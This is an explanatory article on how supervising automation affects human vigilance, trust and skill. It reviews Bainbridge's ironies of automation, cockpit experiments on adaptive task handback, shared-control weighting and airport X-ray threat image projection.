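# Automation that adapts to its user's learning, and the loss of vigilance and skill in supervision

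## Supervising an automated system: skill, understanding and trust

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, chemical plant controllers, lane-keeping systems in cars and AI agents that write software. Most of these systems still involve a person. In supervision, the person watches the system work and corrects, stops or replaces it when it goes wrong. In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both influence the same action, as when a driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel.

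Someone who supervises the same automated system for months learns the task and where the system tends to fail. They may also come to trust it too much, check it less often, or lose the skill they would need to take over suddenly. Some designers try to counter these problems with adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the state or performance of the person or the task. Others use fading, which reduces help step by step as a learner improves. To find out whether such adjustments help, a researcher has to test the person with the automation switched off and compare help fitted to the individual with help on a fixed schedule.

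### What changes with use

Suppose an automatic controller holds the temperature of a chemical reactor steady while an operator watches. The controller's sensor then sticks. The controller keeps heating the reactor, and a separate gauge shows the temperature rising. The operator has to notice the rise, decide that the controller is at fault, and bring the temperature down before the vessel is damaged.

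Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide human oversight of AI systems into monitoring and intervening. They say a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. They also distinguish handover, in which the person takes the job back from a failing system, from error detection, in which the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. An operator who is good at one can still be poor at the other.

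Skill at the task, here running the reactor by hand, matters most once the operator has taken over. It also helps before then, because someone who has often heated the vessel manually knows what an ordinary temperature rise looks like.

An operator's mental model is the operator's beliefs about how the controller works and when it succeeds or fails. Two operators may be equally skilled at running the reactor, but one who knows that the controller reads a single sensor will take the disagreement with the gauge as a warning, while one who believes that it compares several sensors may conclude that the gauge is broken and do nothing. The mental model also affects the takeover, because the operator needs to know whether the heater stays on when the controller is off.

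Trust is harder to define, because researchers have used the word for a belief, an intention and an act. In *Trust in automation*, a review of the psychology, Lee and See define it as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An overloaded operator may leave a controller running despite distrusting it, or may trust it but have no time to switch it on. Records of how often people use a machine therefore measure their reliance and are only indirect evidence of their trust.

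Over-trust is trust that exceeds what a system can reliably do. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They contrast this with operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and a machine's real capability. They also want trust to have resolution and specificity. Resolution means that trust changes appreciably when capability does. If the reactor's controller goes from failing once a year to once a week and the operator's trust barely shifts, resolution is poor. With specificity, an operator might reasonably trust the controller in steady running and distrust it during start-up.

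An operator's skill, mental model and trust do not necessarily change together. After a year without a failure, the operator may trust the controller much more despite having had no practice in manual control and having learned almost nothing about how the controller fails.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic account of how automation affects supervision is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mostly about process plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, reasoned from earlier studies of operators and from what was then known about memory and attention, rather than from a new experiment.

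The argument begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But the designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to automate. The operator is left with the hard parts of the job, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned to support. Typically, he has to watch the automatic system and take over in abnormal conditions.

Automation has also removed the practice that made the hard tasks possible. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators brought it smoothly to the target with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially gain and timing (how far to turn a control, and when), so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.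 On taking over, this operator may make the process oscillate, and will then struggle to tell whether the original fault or the correction is the cause. Takeovers also call for more skill than average, because they usually happen when something is already wrong.

Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people use it less often. Bainbridge argues that people develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This problem differs from skill atrophy, the decline of a skill a person once had, because the later operators would never have acquired the skills.

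Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over within seconds has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for people to monitor an automated system effectively. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when the computer decides faster than a person can and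 uses more information. The operator cannot check each decision and can judge only whether it looks acceptable, even though the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Parts of this had experimental support at the time. Strauch, in the 2017 tribute *Ironies of Automation*, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Bainbridge herself reports results that complicate the picture. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better overall performance on a single control loop, but that an autopilot gave better performance in a busier cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots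 using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore improve a supervisor's thinking when the workload is excessive, and the case against it is strongest when the supervisor has too little to do.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Neither fully prepares operators for an unforeseen fault. She was also cautious about machines that adapt. William Rouse had suggested that a computer might identify the type of skill an operator was using and change the displays to match. Bainbridge replied that nobody knew how much operators would be confused by displays that changed outside their control, and that operators need time to shift between monitoring and controlling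 even when they choose when to do so. A person sharing work with a computer must also know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of duties.

Later researchers gave names to parts of her argument. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of the relevant state of things. For the reactor operator, this includes the current temperature, its direction and what the controller is doing about it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the handicap of someone who has been watching a system and must suddenly run it. Lost skill accounts for some of that handicap. The rest comes from low situation awareness, which develops because attention lapses, because the person receives information passively instead of seeking it out as a controller would, and because automation changes or removes the feedback that manual work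 provided. Skill fades through long disuse and returns with practice, but even an expert can lose track of a process within one shift, and can recover it after some minutes with the instruments if that much time is available.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human direction. Such an agent can produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than its user can review them, while repeatedly asking the user to approve steps. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of these systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper reviews other people's studies and self-reports and includes no new experiment.

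### Telling complacency, bias and atrophy apart

Suppose the temperature in the reactor gets out of control. Investigators might blame "over-reliance on automation" in their accident report, a phrase that would cover at least three different events.

If the operator never looked at the gauge, that would be automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant and so missing some or catching them late. If the operator saw the temperature rising but did nothing because the controller had raised no alarm, that is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alarm, against other available evidence. If the operator saw the problem at once and switched to manual, but set the temperature swinging because they hadn't controlled it by hand for four years, that is skill atrophy, also called deskilling, provided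 they could once have done it properly.

To identify complacency, a researcher needs a record of what a person checked, such as their eye movements or the instruments they consulted, along with the failures they missed. The researcher also has to compare the rate of checking with the rate at which the machine fails. A low rate of checking does not by itself show complacency, since there is little reason to look every minute at a machine that fails once in ten years. The first laboratory experiments on complacency, which used a simulated flight task, measured how many failures people detected, which is only part of the evidence needed.

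A good test for automation bias is to give people the same cases with and without the machine's advice. If they do worse with wrong advice than with none, even though the evidence against that advice was available to them, the advice has misled them. Eye movements also help, because they can show that the person looked at the contrary evidence and still followed the advice.

Researchers can measure skill loss only when the automation is off and the person knows it is off. They also need an earlier score from the same person or, failing that, a comparable group who kept practising. Without either, they can't tell whether someone who performs poorly has lost the skill or was never good at the task.

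The three can reinforce one another. Operators who doubt their manual skill have a reason to go along with the controller, and those who always go along with it get no practice. Over-trust is an attitude that may cause both complacency and bias. Missed checks do not prove over-trust, since a tired or overworked operator may check too little while hardly trusting the machine.

### Sharing control, and scoring the person alone

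In shared autonomy, the person's contribution is hard to see even when nothing goes wrong. The usual way to combine the two inputs is a weighted average:

command = a × machine's input + (1 − a) × person's input

The weight a ranges from 0, when the person has full control, to 1, when the machine does. Suppose a is 0.8, the machine steers 10 degrees to the left and the person holds the wheel straight, at 0 degrees. The combined command is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 degrees to the left. The car takes the bend, and because the person's hands were on the wheel throughout, they may believe that their own steering was responsible.

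Choosing a is harder than the arithmetic. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) lists some of the factors it depends on, including the context of the task, the uncertainty of the robot's plan, and the user's intention, preferences and skill. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), a rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction of what the user wants, up to a ceiling of 0.8. The user therefore always keeps some control, and can let the robot carry on alone by giving no input. The robot arm controller in *BlenDAgger* (2026) computes separate weights for horizontal position, height and rotation. It gives the person more control when the person's input is large or departs from the robot's planned action, or when the plan is uncertain. It also smooths the weight over time so that the person can react to the change.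 Neither rule sets the weight by the user's skill, which a robot would have to estimate from behaviour.

The same formula shows why assisted performance (how well the person and the machine do together) is a poor guide to unassisted performance (how well the person does without the machine's help). Suppose the machine steers perfectly and a beginner's steering is off by 10 degrees. With a at 0.8, the combined error is 2 degrees. After a month of practice, the beginner's own error has halved to 5 degrees, but the combined error has fallen only from 2 degrees to 1. The learning curve (the change in a person's performance with practice) therefore looks much flatter with the machine on than off, and a decline in skill would look smaller in the same way.

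If the machine adapts, the curve can be completely misleading. Suppose *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over the same month, as a fading schedule might require. The combined error is then 0.4 × 5, or 2 degrees, so the assisted score is unchanged even though the person steers twice as well. The score can also stay the same if *a* rises while the person gets worse. Only a test with *a* set to 0 can distinguish these cases.

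Asking people how much of the result is theirs is not a reliable test either. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants steered a moving dot into a square with the left and right keys. The computer executed every key press in one condition and ignored the wrong ones in the other. In the second condition, the dot followed fewer of the participants' commands but reached the square faster, and participants felt more in control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, a later paper on the same question, says participants did not notice the help, which might explain the result. But *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people's sense of control when they work with machines, reports that ratings of control follow performance even when participants know that outside factors largely produced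 it.

The effect has a limit. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. A tone followed each click, and participants estimated the interval between the two. People tend to judge such an interval shorter when they feel that they caused the tone, so the estimates served as an indirect measure of felt control. By this measure, felt control held up under mild help but fell significantly under medium and high help. None of these experiments asked people how well they would do alone. Overrating one's skill is different from feeling in control of a dot and has to be tested separately, by asking people to predict their performance without help and then switching the help off.

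Bainbridge also worried that the best display for an operator's immediate performance might be a poor one for learning. People remember material better the more they have had to process its meaning, so an operator whose display is so clear that it requires no thought might learn little about the plant.

### Why better automation need not mean fewer uncaught errors

A natural reply to all this is that machines improve, and that a supervisor's lapses matter less as failures become rarer. Whether that is so depends on how much the supervisor's performance changes along with the machine's. The number of failures that get past both is

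uncaught failures = actions × failure rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a machine performs 1,000 actions and fails in 10% of them, and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures. Of the 100 failures, 20 are missed. A better machine fails in only 4% of its actions, but if the supervisor, seeing fewer failures, catches only 50% of them, 20 of the 40 failures are still missed. The two changes cancel out because the failure rate has fallen by a factor of 2.5 and the share missed has risen by the same factor, from 20% to 50%. With the better machine, only 8 failures would be missed if the supervisor still caught 80%, but 24 would be missed, more than with the old machine, if the supervisor caught 40%.

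The figures are invented, but *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on how people oversee autonomous systems, describes the tendency behind them as an "automation conundrum": the more reliable and autonomous a system becomes, the lower its operators' situation awareness, and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. The supervisor also gets less practice. In the example, the number of failures they catch and correct drops from 80 to 20.

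How far the share of failures that supervisors catch falls has to be measured in each case. It can fall even when their attention and skill are unchanged, because a better machine may have eliminated the obvious failures and kept the subtle ones, which are harder for any supervisor to spot. An experimenter can check for this by planting identical failures in the output of both the better and the worse machine. If people catch fewer of them with the better machine, the difference comes from the people. Planting failures is riskier at work. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often.

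## Laboratory cockpits: missed failures and handing the task back

Much of what researchers know about missed automation failures comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop flight simulation in which they could schedule failures. It presents three tasks in separate windows on one screen. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window. They also switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, while flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops for a minute. The third task is to watch four engine gauges, whose pointers fluctuate around the middle of the scale, and press a key when a pointer settles away from the middle. Most participants in these studies were not pilots.

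Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, ran many of these experiments. Typically, he and his colleagues automated the gauges, while participants did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes how they staged failures of the automation. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on while the pointer sat off-centre, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press the key for that gauge. The program then reset the gauge even if the participant had not responded, so someone who was looking elsewhere could miss a failure without ever finding out.

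The experimenters told participants that the gauges would be automated and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked for four 30-minute sessions. For some, the automation's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed constant at either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

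The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. People should therefore miss more failures when the automation's quality is constant than when it goes up and down, even if the average quality is the same.

In the first 10 minutes the two groups did not differ significantly, but in each of the remaining eleven 10-minute blocks the people with varying automation caught more failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under unchanging automation stayed low. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects early reports from the same laboratory for the US Navy, and one of them gives the rate under unchanging automation as about 32%. The same people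 had caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without automation.

When the automation's reliability stayed constant, how reliable it was made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People backing up a computer that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were about as inattentive as people backing up one that missed 2. The worse computer caught 9 malfunctions and the person caught about a third of the other 7, for a total of roughly 11. That is slightly fewer than the 12 a person working by hand would have caught at a 75% detection rate. With the better computer, the pair caught between 14 and 15, of which the computer caught 14.

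For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off to imitate a total breakdown. The people used to constant automation improved, but not to the level of the other group. This comes close to a test of unassisted performance. However, the experimenters did not announce the shutdown, so a low score could mean that someone had not yet realised that the automation had stopped.

In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They detected malfunctions very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. The malfunctions were evidently easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel.

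Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later used results like these to explain complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attribute it more to how people divide limited attention than to a fault of character. When several tasks compete, people shift attention from the one a machine seems to be handling to the ones only they can do. Tracking their eyes may not reveal the loss, because a person can look at a gauge without taking in its reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. In one example from Morrison's collection, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when working by hand and about 55% when backing up the automation, a smaller drop than nonpilots showed.

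Moving attention to the manual tasks may also have been a sensible response to the instructions. Nobody had told the participants how many seconds of poor tracking were as bad as one missed gauge, so nobody can calculate how often they should have checked the gauges. Their indifference to the computer's reliability is better evidence of a real lapse, because a computer that misses 7 malfunctions in 10 minutes needs more checking than one that misses 2, however serious a missed gauge is.

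### One failure in half an hour

Critics could fairly object that automation fails far more often in the laboratory than at work. A cockpit system that missed an engine fault every minute or two would never enter service. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman partly addressed this objection in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where each 30-minute session contained only one automation failure.

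People who had only a simple display to watch were more likely to miss a failure late in a session than one early in it.

That result complicates the attentional account, because these people's attention lapsed even though no other task was competing for it, much as in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. In the 1993 experiments, people with only the gauges to watch did well, perhaps because watching four moving pointers kept them busy enough to stay alert. If so, simplifying a supervisor's display could make the supervisor worse at monitoring it.

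One failure in half an hour is still far more than most real systems produce. Parasuraman and colleagues argued in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even if automation were between 99% and 100% reliable, but they were extrapolating from automation that missed at least one malfunction in eight. Detection probably gets worse as failures get rarer, as it does when people at work search for rare targets. But checking less also becomes more reasonable. The experiments show that detection can fall steeply within 20 minutes, but they are a poor guide to how many failures a working pilot would miss.

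### Returning the gauges for ten minutes

If people stop attending to a task because a machine does it, a designer can give the task back to them now and then. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Researchers first tested whether switching back and forth did any harm. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 nonpilots work for 10 minutes by hand, 10 minutes with one of the three tasks automated, and 10 minutes by hand again, and repeat the cycle in four sessions. They did no worse after returning to manual control than before the automation. This comparison bears on skill because it tested people without the machine, but nobody would expect a skill to decay in 10 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that lost skill and degraded mental models were more likely when automation runs for long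 periods.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, then tested whether handing the gauges back to people for 10 minutes would help them catch more of the automation's failures once it resumed. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions with the gauges automated. In one group, everyone took over the gauges in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes with automation. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over. A control group kept the automation throughout.

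Both groups that were handed the task back caught more failures afterwards. In an early account of the experiment in Morrison's collection, based on 18 nonpilots, all the groups caught about 35% of failures before the handback, and the two handback groups averaged about 62% after it. A companion paper reports that they caught about 60% in the first 10 minutes after the handback, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, and that the gap narrowed over the remaining blocks. Experienced pilots also improved, in a version that used only the scheduled handback.

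Because the benefit faded, the researchers had another group of nonpilots take over the gauges twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve 10-minute blocks. This group's detection rate after the handbacks stayed significantly above its earlier level. The researchers concluded that the higher the detection rate an employer needs, the more often people must do the job by hand.

The individual trigger and the fixed schedule produced about the same gain, but the experiment hardly tested whether tailoring the handback to the person helps. The trigger fired when someone had caught fewer than 57% of failures, and the average was about 35%, so most people in the triggered group probably got the same 10 minutes, at the same point in the experiment, as everyone in the scheduled group. The experiment also applied the trigger only once, and the trigger could not move the handback to a better time, lengthen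 it, or repeat it when someone's detection began to slip again.

A follow-up experiment compared the schedule with two versions of the trigger, one of which let participants refuse the handback. Preliminary results showed no clear advantage for any of the three. The researchers suggested choosing between methods on other grounds, such as workload or pilots' preferences. A trigger may have the advantage of not interrupting people who are monitoring well, which detection scores would not show.

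Interrupting people less often may help them perform better. In another experiment from the same programme, participants could switch on automatic tracking for two minutes whenever they liked. In other sessions the computer switched it on at the times a different participant had chosen, so that the number and timing of the changes were equal. Performance suffered slightly in both cases, but less when participants chose the times themselves, and more when there were more switches. These results were also preliminary, but they agree with Bainbridge's worry about displays that change outside the operator's control. A trigger that reacted to every lapse could switch often enough to do more harm than a fixed schedule might.

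### A trigger that adds automation

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment that gave people less work when they monitored badly, whereas the cockpit experiments gave them more. The 16 participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the drone, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and watched a map, pressing the space bar if an icon moved. People are bad at noticing such changes when they are busy. In a preliminary experiment without automation, 16 other participants detected between about 9% and 44% of the changes, depending on the conditions.

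The automation was a program that identified the drone's targets. In the "static" condition, it came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had caught fewer than half of the four icon changes so far. In a third condition, participants worked without it.

Participants caught 57.8% of the icon changes in the second half of the mission with adaptive automation, compared with 42.9% with static automation. With adaptive automation, they also rated their workload lower (23.8 out of 100, compared with 32.5) and answered more questions about the situation correctly, though the difference in correct answers was not significant. The paper reports the gain in change detection as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but the relative gain calculated from the scores is about 35%.

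This gain is weak evidence that adapting help to the individual works, because the adaptive rule rarely did anything different from the static one. Under high workload, the trigger fired for all 16 participants both times they did the mission. Under low workload, it fired for 13 of them the first time and 15 the second. In 60 of 64 missions, then, people in the adaptive condition got the same help at the same moment as people in the static condition. Parasuraman and colleagues report that their results held when they left out the participants who had not received the automation. But the remaining participants were treated the same way in both conditions, so the trigger cannot explain the gain among them. The gain may be due to chance, or to some difference between the conditions that the paper does not describe.

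In the second half of the mission, the other 13 people caught up with the three who had not needed help at first. The researchers take this as a sign that adaptive automation evens out performance. Some of it would have happened anyway, because a score based on four icon changes depends a good deal on luck, and people who score high on one such test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

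A deeper difference between this design and the cockpit one is how the researchers interpreted a low detection rate. In 1996 they took it as a sign that a person had too little to do with the gauges, and gave the gauges back. In 2009 they took it as a sign that the person had too much to do, and took work away. Either interpretation can be right, because someone who misses things from trusting the machine too much may get worse with more automation, while someone who is overloaded may get worse with less. A trigger based only on a detection score can't distinguish these cases, so choosing the right response requires another measure, such as workload or where the person is looking. The 2009 study doesn't report whether people caught the target-identification program's mistakes, so it is unclear whether the extra help made them complacent about it.

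### Attempts to repeat the result

NASA's *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software* is the 1990s task set rebuilt for newer versions of Windows, with essentially the same tasks. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, used both versions, on cathode-ray and flat screens. Mustapha Mouloua, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 1996 experiment. They randomly assigned 60 people to five groups. Four groups took over the gauges midway, and the fifth, using the original software on a cathode-ray screen, did not.

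Handing the task back had no significant effect. Groups of about a dozen could easily be too small to show a modest benefit, but the original gain was larger, from roughly 35% to 62% of failures detected, and the groups that first showed it appear to have been even smaller. Stader and colleagues also found that monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the software. If a redesigned screen can change how many failures people catch, then the detection rates from the 1990s depended partly on the screens people used.

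Another experiment recorded where people looked, which the early work had not done. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues used an open version of the task battery for 90 minutes, with automation at four levels of reliability, and compared people who had planned periods of manual control with people who had none. Among those who had none, people whose automation never failed looked at the automated task less and less, while people whose automation always failed looked at it more and more. The more people trusted the automation, the less they looked at the task. This seems sensible, although looking less at a machine that never fails would leave a person exposed if it started to fail.

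The manual periods made both trends much smaller. That helps where people would otherwise have stopped looking at a reliable machine. But where the automation was useless, looking also increased less among people who had manual periods. Regular handbacks may keep attention steady more than they match it to how reliable the automation is.

Recent reviews are more favourable to adaptive automation in general. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry, and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust also developed better when changes followed a cue from the person or from events. The review's search found 280 records, of which about 50 were read in full and about 35 were included. An average over so few studies is of limited help in judging the handback, because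 "adaptive automation" covers designs that take work from people as well as designs that return it. The review also leaves out the cockpit experiments of the 1990s, because it starts in 2000.

### What ten minutes by hand could restore

If the handback does work, at least under some conditions, ten minutes with the gauges could help in three ways. It could draw the person's attention back to the gauges, so that they routinely glance at them again. It could correct a mistaken mental model, because someone who misses failures also misses the evidence that failures happen. Or it could restore practice at spotting a pointer slightly off-centre.

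Practice is the least likely of these. People had caught about three-quarters of malfunctions by hand after only 10 minutes of training, so they had little skill to lose, and 40 minutes is a short time to lose it. They also did much better during the manual block than just before it. If their skill had decayed, they should have done badly in that block, at least at first. For the same reason, the experiments provide almost no evidence about skill atrophy. Testing for that would require people to go weeks or months without practice.

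Attention is the explanation that best fits the fading. A habit of glancing at the gauges would last for the next few minutes, then weaken as the tracking and fuel tasks took up attention. A second handback would renew it. The eye movements that Avril and colleagues recorded are also consistent with this explanation.

A corrected mental model ought to last longer, since people do not usually forget within half an hour that a machine is unreliable. But the evidence does not rule out this explanation. The 1993 experiments found that varying reliability kept detection high without any handback, perhaps because people learned from each change that they could not take the machine's performance for granted. The belief that a machine is unreliable can also weaken, as a habit can. Someone who returns to automation, misses the next few failures and sees only the computer's successful corrections has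 some reason to conclude that the machine has improved.

The control groups in the handback experiments kept using the automation, so the results cannot show whether manual work improved detection by changing people's beliefs about the automation or by changing their attention. A better experiment would add one group that keeps the automation but receives a list of the failures it has just missed, and another that works the gauges by hand without learning how often the automation had failed. If the list alone raised detection as much as the manual work did, an on-screen message could replace the period of manual work.

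## Airport X-ray screeners: planted test images and adaptive training

Airport screeners already receive messages of this kind. A screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides which bags a colleague should search. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener raises the alarm, then displays a message saying that the screener caught or missed a test item. After an alarm, the screener inspects the bag again without the fictional item. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to suggestions about radar monitors and factory inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

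Airports plant images of threats in X-ray scans because real threats almost never appear. A screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, so supervisors can't tell a good screener from a bad one by counting known misses. They know which scans contain planted images, and these appear often enough to measure how well each screener detects them. At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), 2.9% of cabin bags contained a planted image, and the average screener saw 345 in half a year. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

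The method also avoids the problem Bainbridge foresaw with deliberately making computers fail. The X-ray machine works normally throughout, so a test gives the screener no reason to distrust it.

### Fewer catches without less skill

A screener's hit rate is the share of threats they report, and their false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they report. Neither alone is enough to judge skill, since someone who reported every bag would have a hit rate of 100%.

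Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence of a threat. Bags with threats give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the screener raises the alarm when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

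Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Suppose that in January a screener catches 80% of threats and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless bags. Sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. By June the screener catches only 65% of threats, but false alarms have dropped to 4%. Sensitivity is now 0.39 − (−1.75), still about 2.1. The screener can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as before, but needs more evidence before raising the alarm. The criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two z values, measures this reluctance and has risen from 0.22 to 0.68.

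In June this screener sends 40 of every 1,000 harmless bags for a search, down from 100 in January, so the queue moves faster but more weapons get through. An employer would not address this change by giving more lessons in what a bomb looks like, because the screener has become more reluctant to order a search. Detection rates from the laboratory cockpits should also be read with caution, because a detection rate alone cannot show whether people have lost sensitivity or become more reluctant to respond.

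Screeners differ widely in how readily they raise the alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months. Their alarm rates on bags without a test image ranged from 0% to 19%. These rates could include discoveries of real prohibited items, which the software could not distinguish from false alarms. Screeners of hold baggage usually sit away from the passengers and their luggage, so the software can show them complete images of invented bags, some with a bomb and some without, and count false alarms properly.

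Even then, d′ depends on the assumption that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width. In a separate analysis, Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners' results departed systematically from that model, and they recommended reporting a related measure, A′, alongside d′. The screener in the example may therefore have lost or gained a little skill between January and June without d′ showing it.

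### How many test images it takes to judge one person

A score that triggers retraining has to be reliable, meaning that differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect real differences between the screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger tested this by correlating screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. For cabin baggage, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

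The cabin images were too easy, so nearly everyone scored close to the maximum and the ranking depended mostly on chance. The cabin software also inserted each weapon at a random position in whichever bag was being screened, so some screeners got harder images than others. In the hold-baggage system, each bomb always appeared in the same position in the same bag.

Buser and colleagues studied the same question using 1.2 million test images shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years. In the first half-year, 93 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for an individual, required 159 images, and 0.9 required 357. By the last half-year, hit rates had risen and the screeners differed less from one another. Reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 then required 189, 324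 and 728 images per person, and no screener saw as many as 728 in that half-year.

With fewer test images, a screener's score is less reliable. Suppose a screener's true hit rate is 80% and an airport retrains anyone who scores below 75%. With 50 images, this screener would score below 75% by chance nearly one time in five. With 350 images, it would happen about one time in a hundred. But the average screener takes six months to see 350 images, so the score is useless for spotting a bad hour or a tired week. The cockpit experiments could react to an individual after 40 minutes only because they staged more than one malfunction a minute.

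Planted-image scores reflect the ability to find real weapons. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners caught the items in 79% of the tests. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to an average screener improving from 79% to about 85%. The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. The odds of detection were almost 90% lower on the most complex tests than on the simplest. Planted-image scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

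### Why people miss rare threats

Planting test images may also help simply by making threats appear on the screen more often, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2005, and later experiments found it in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

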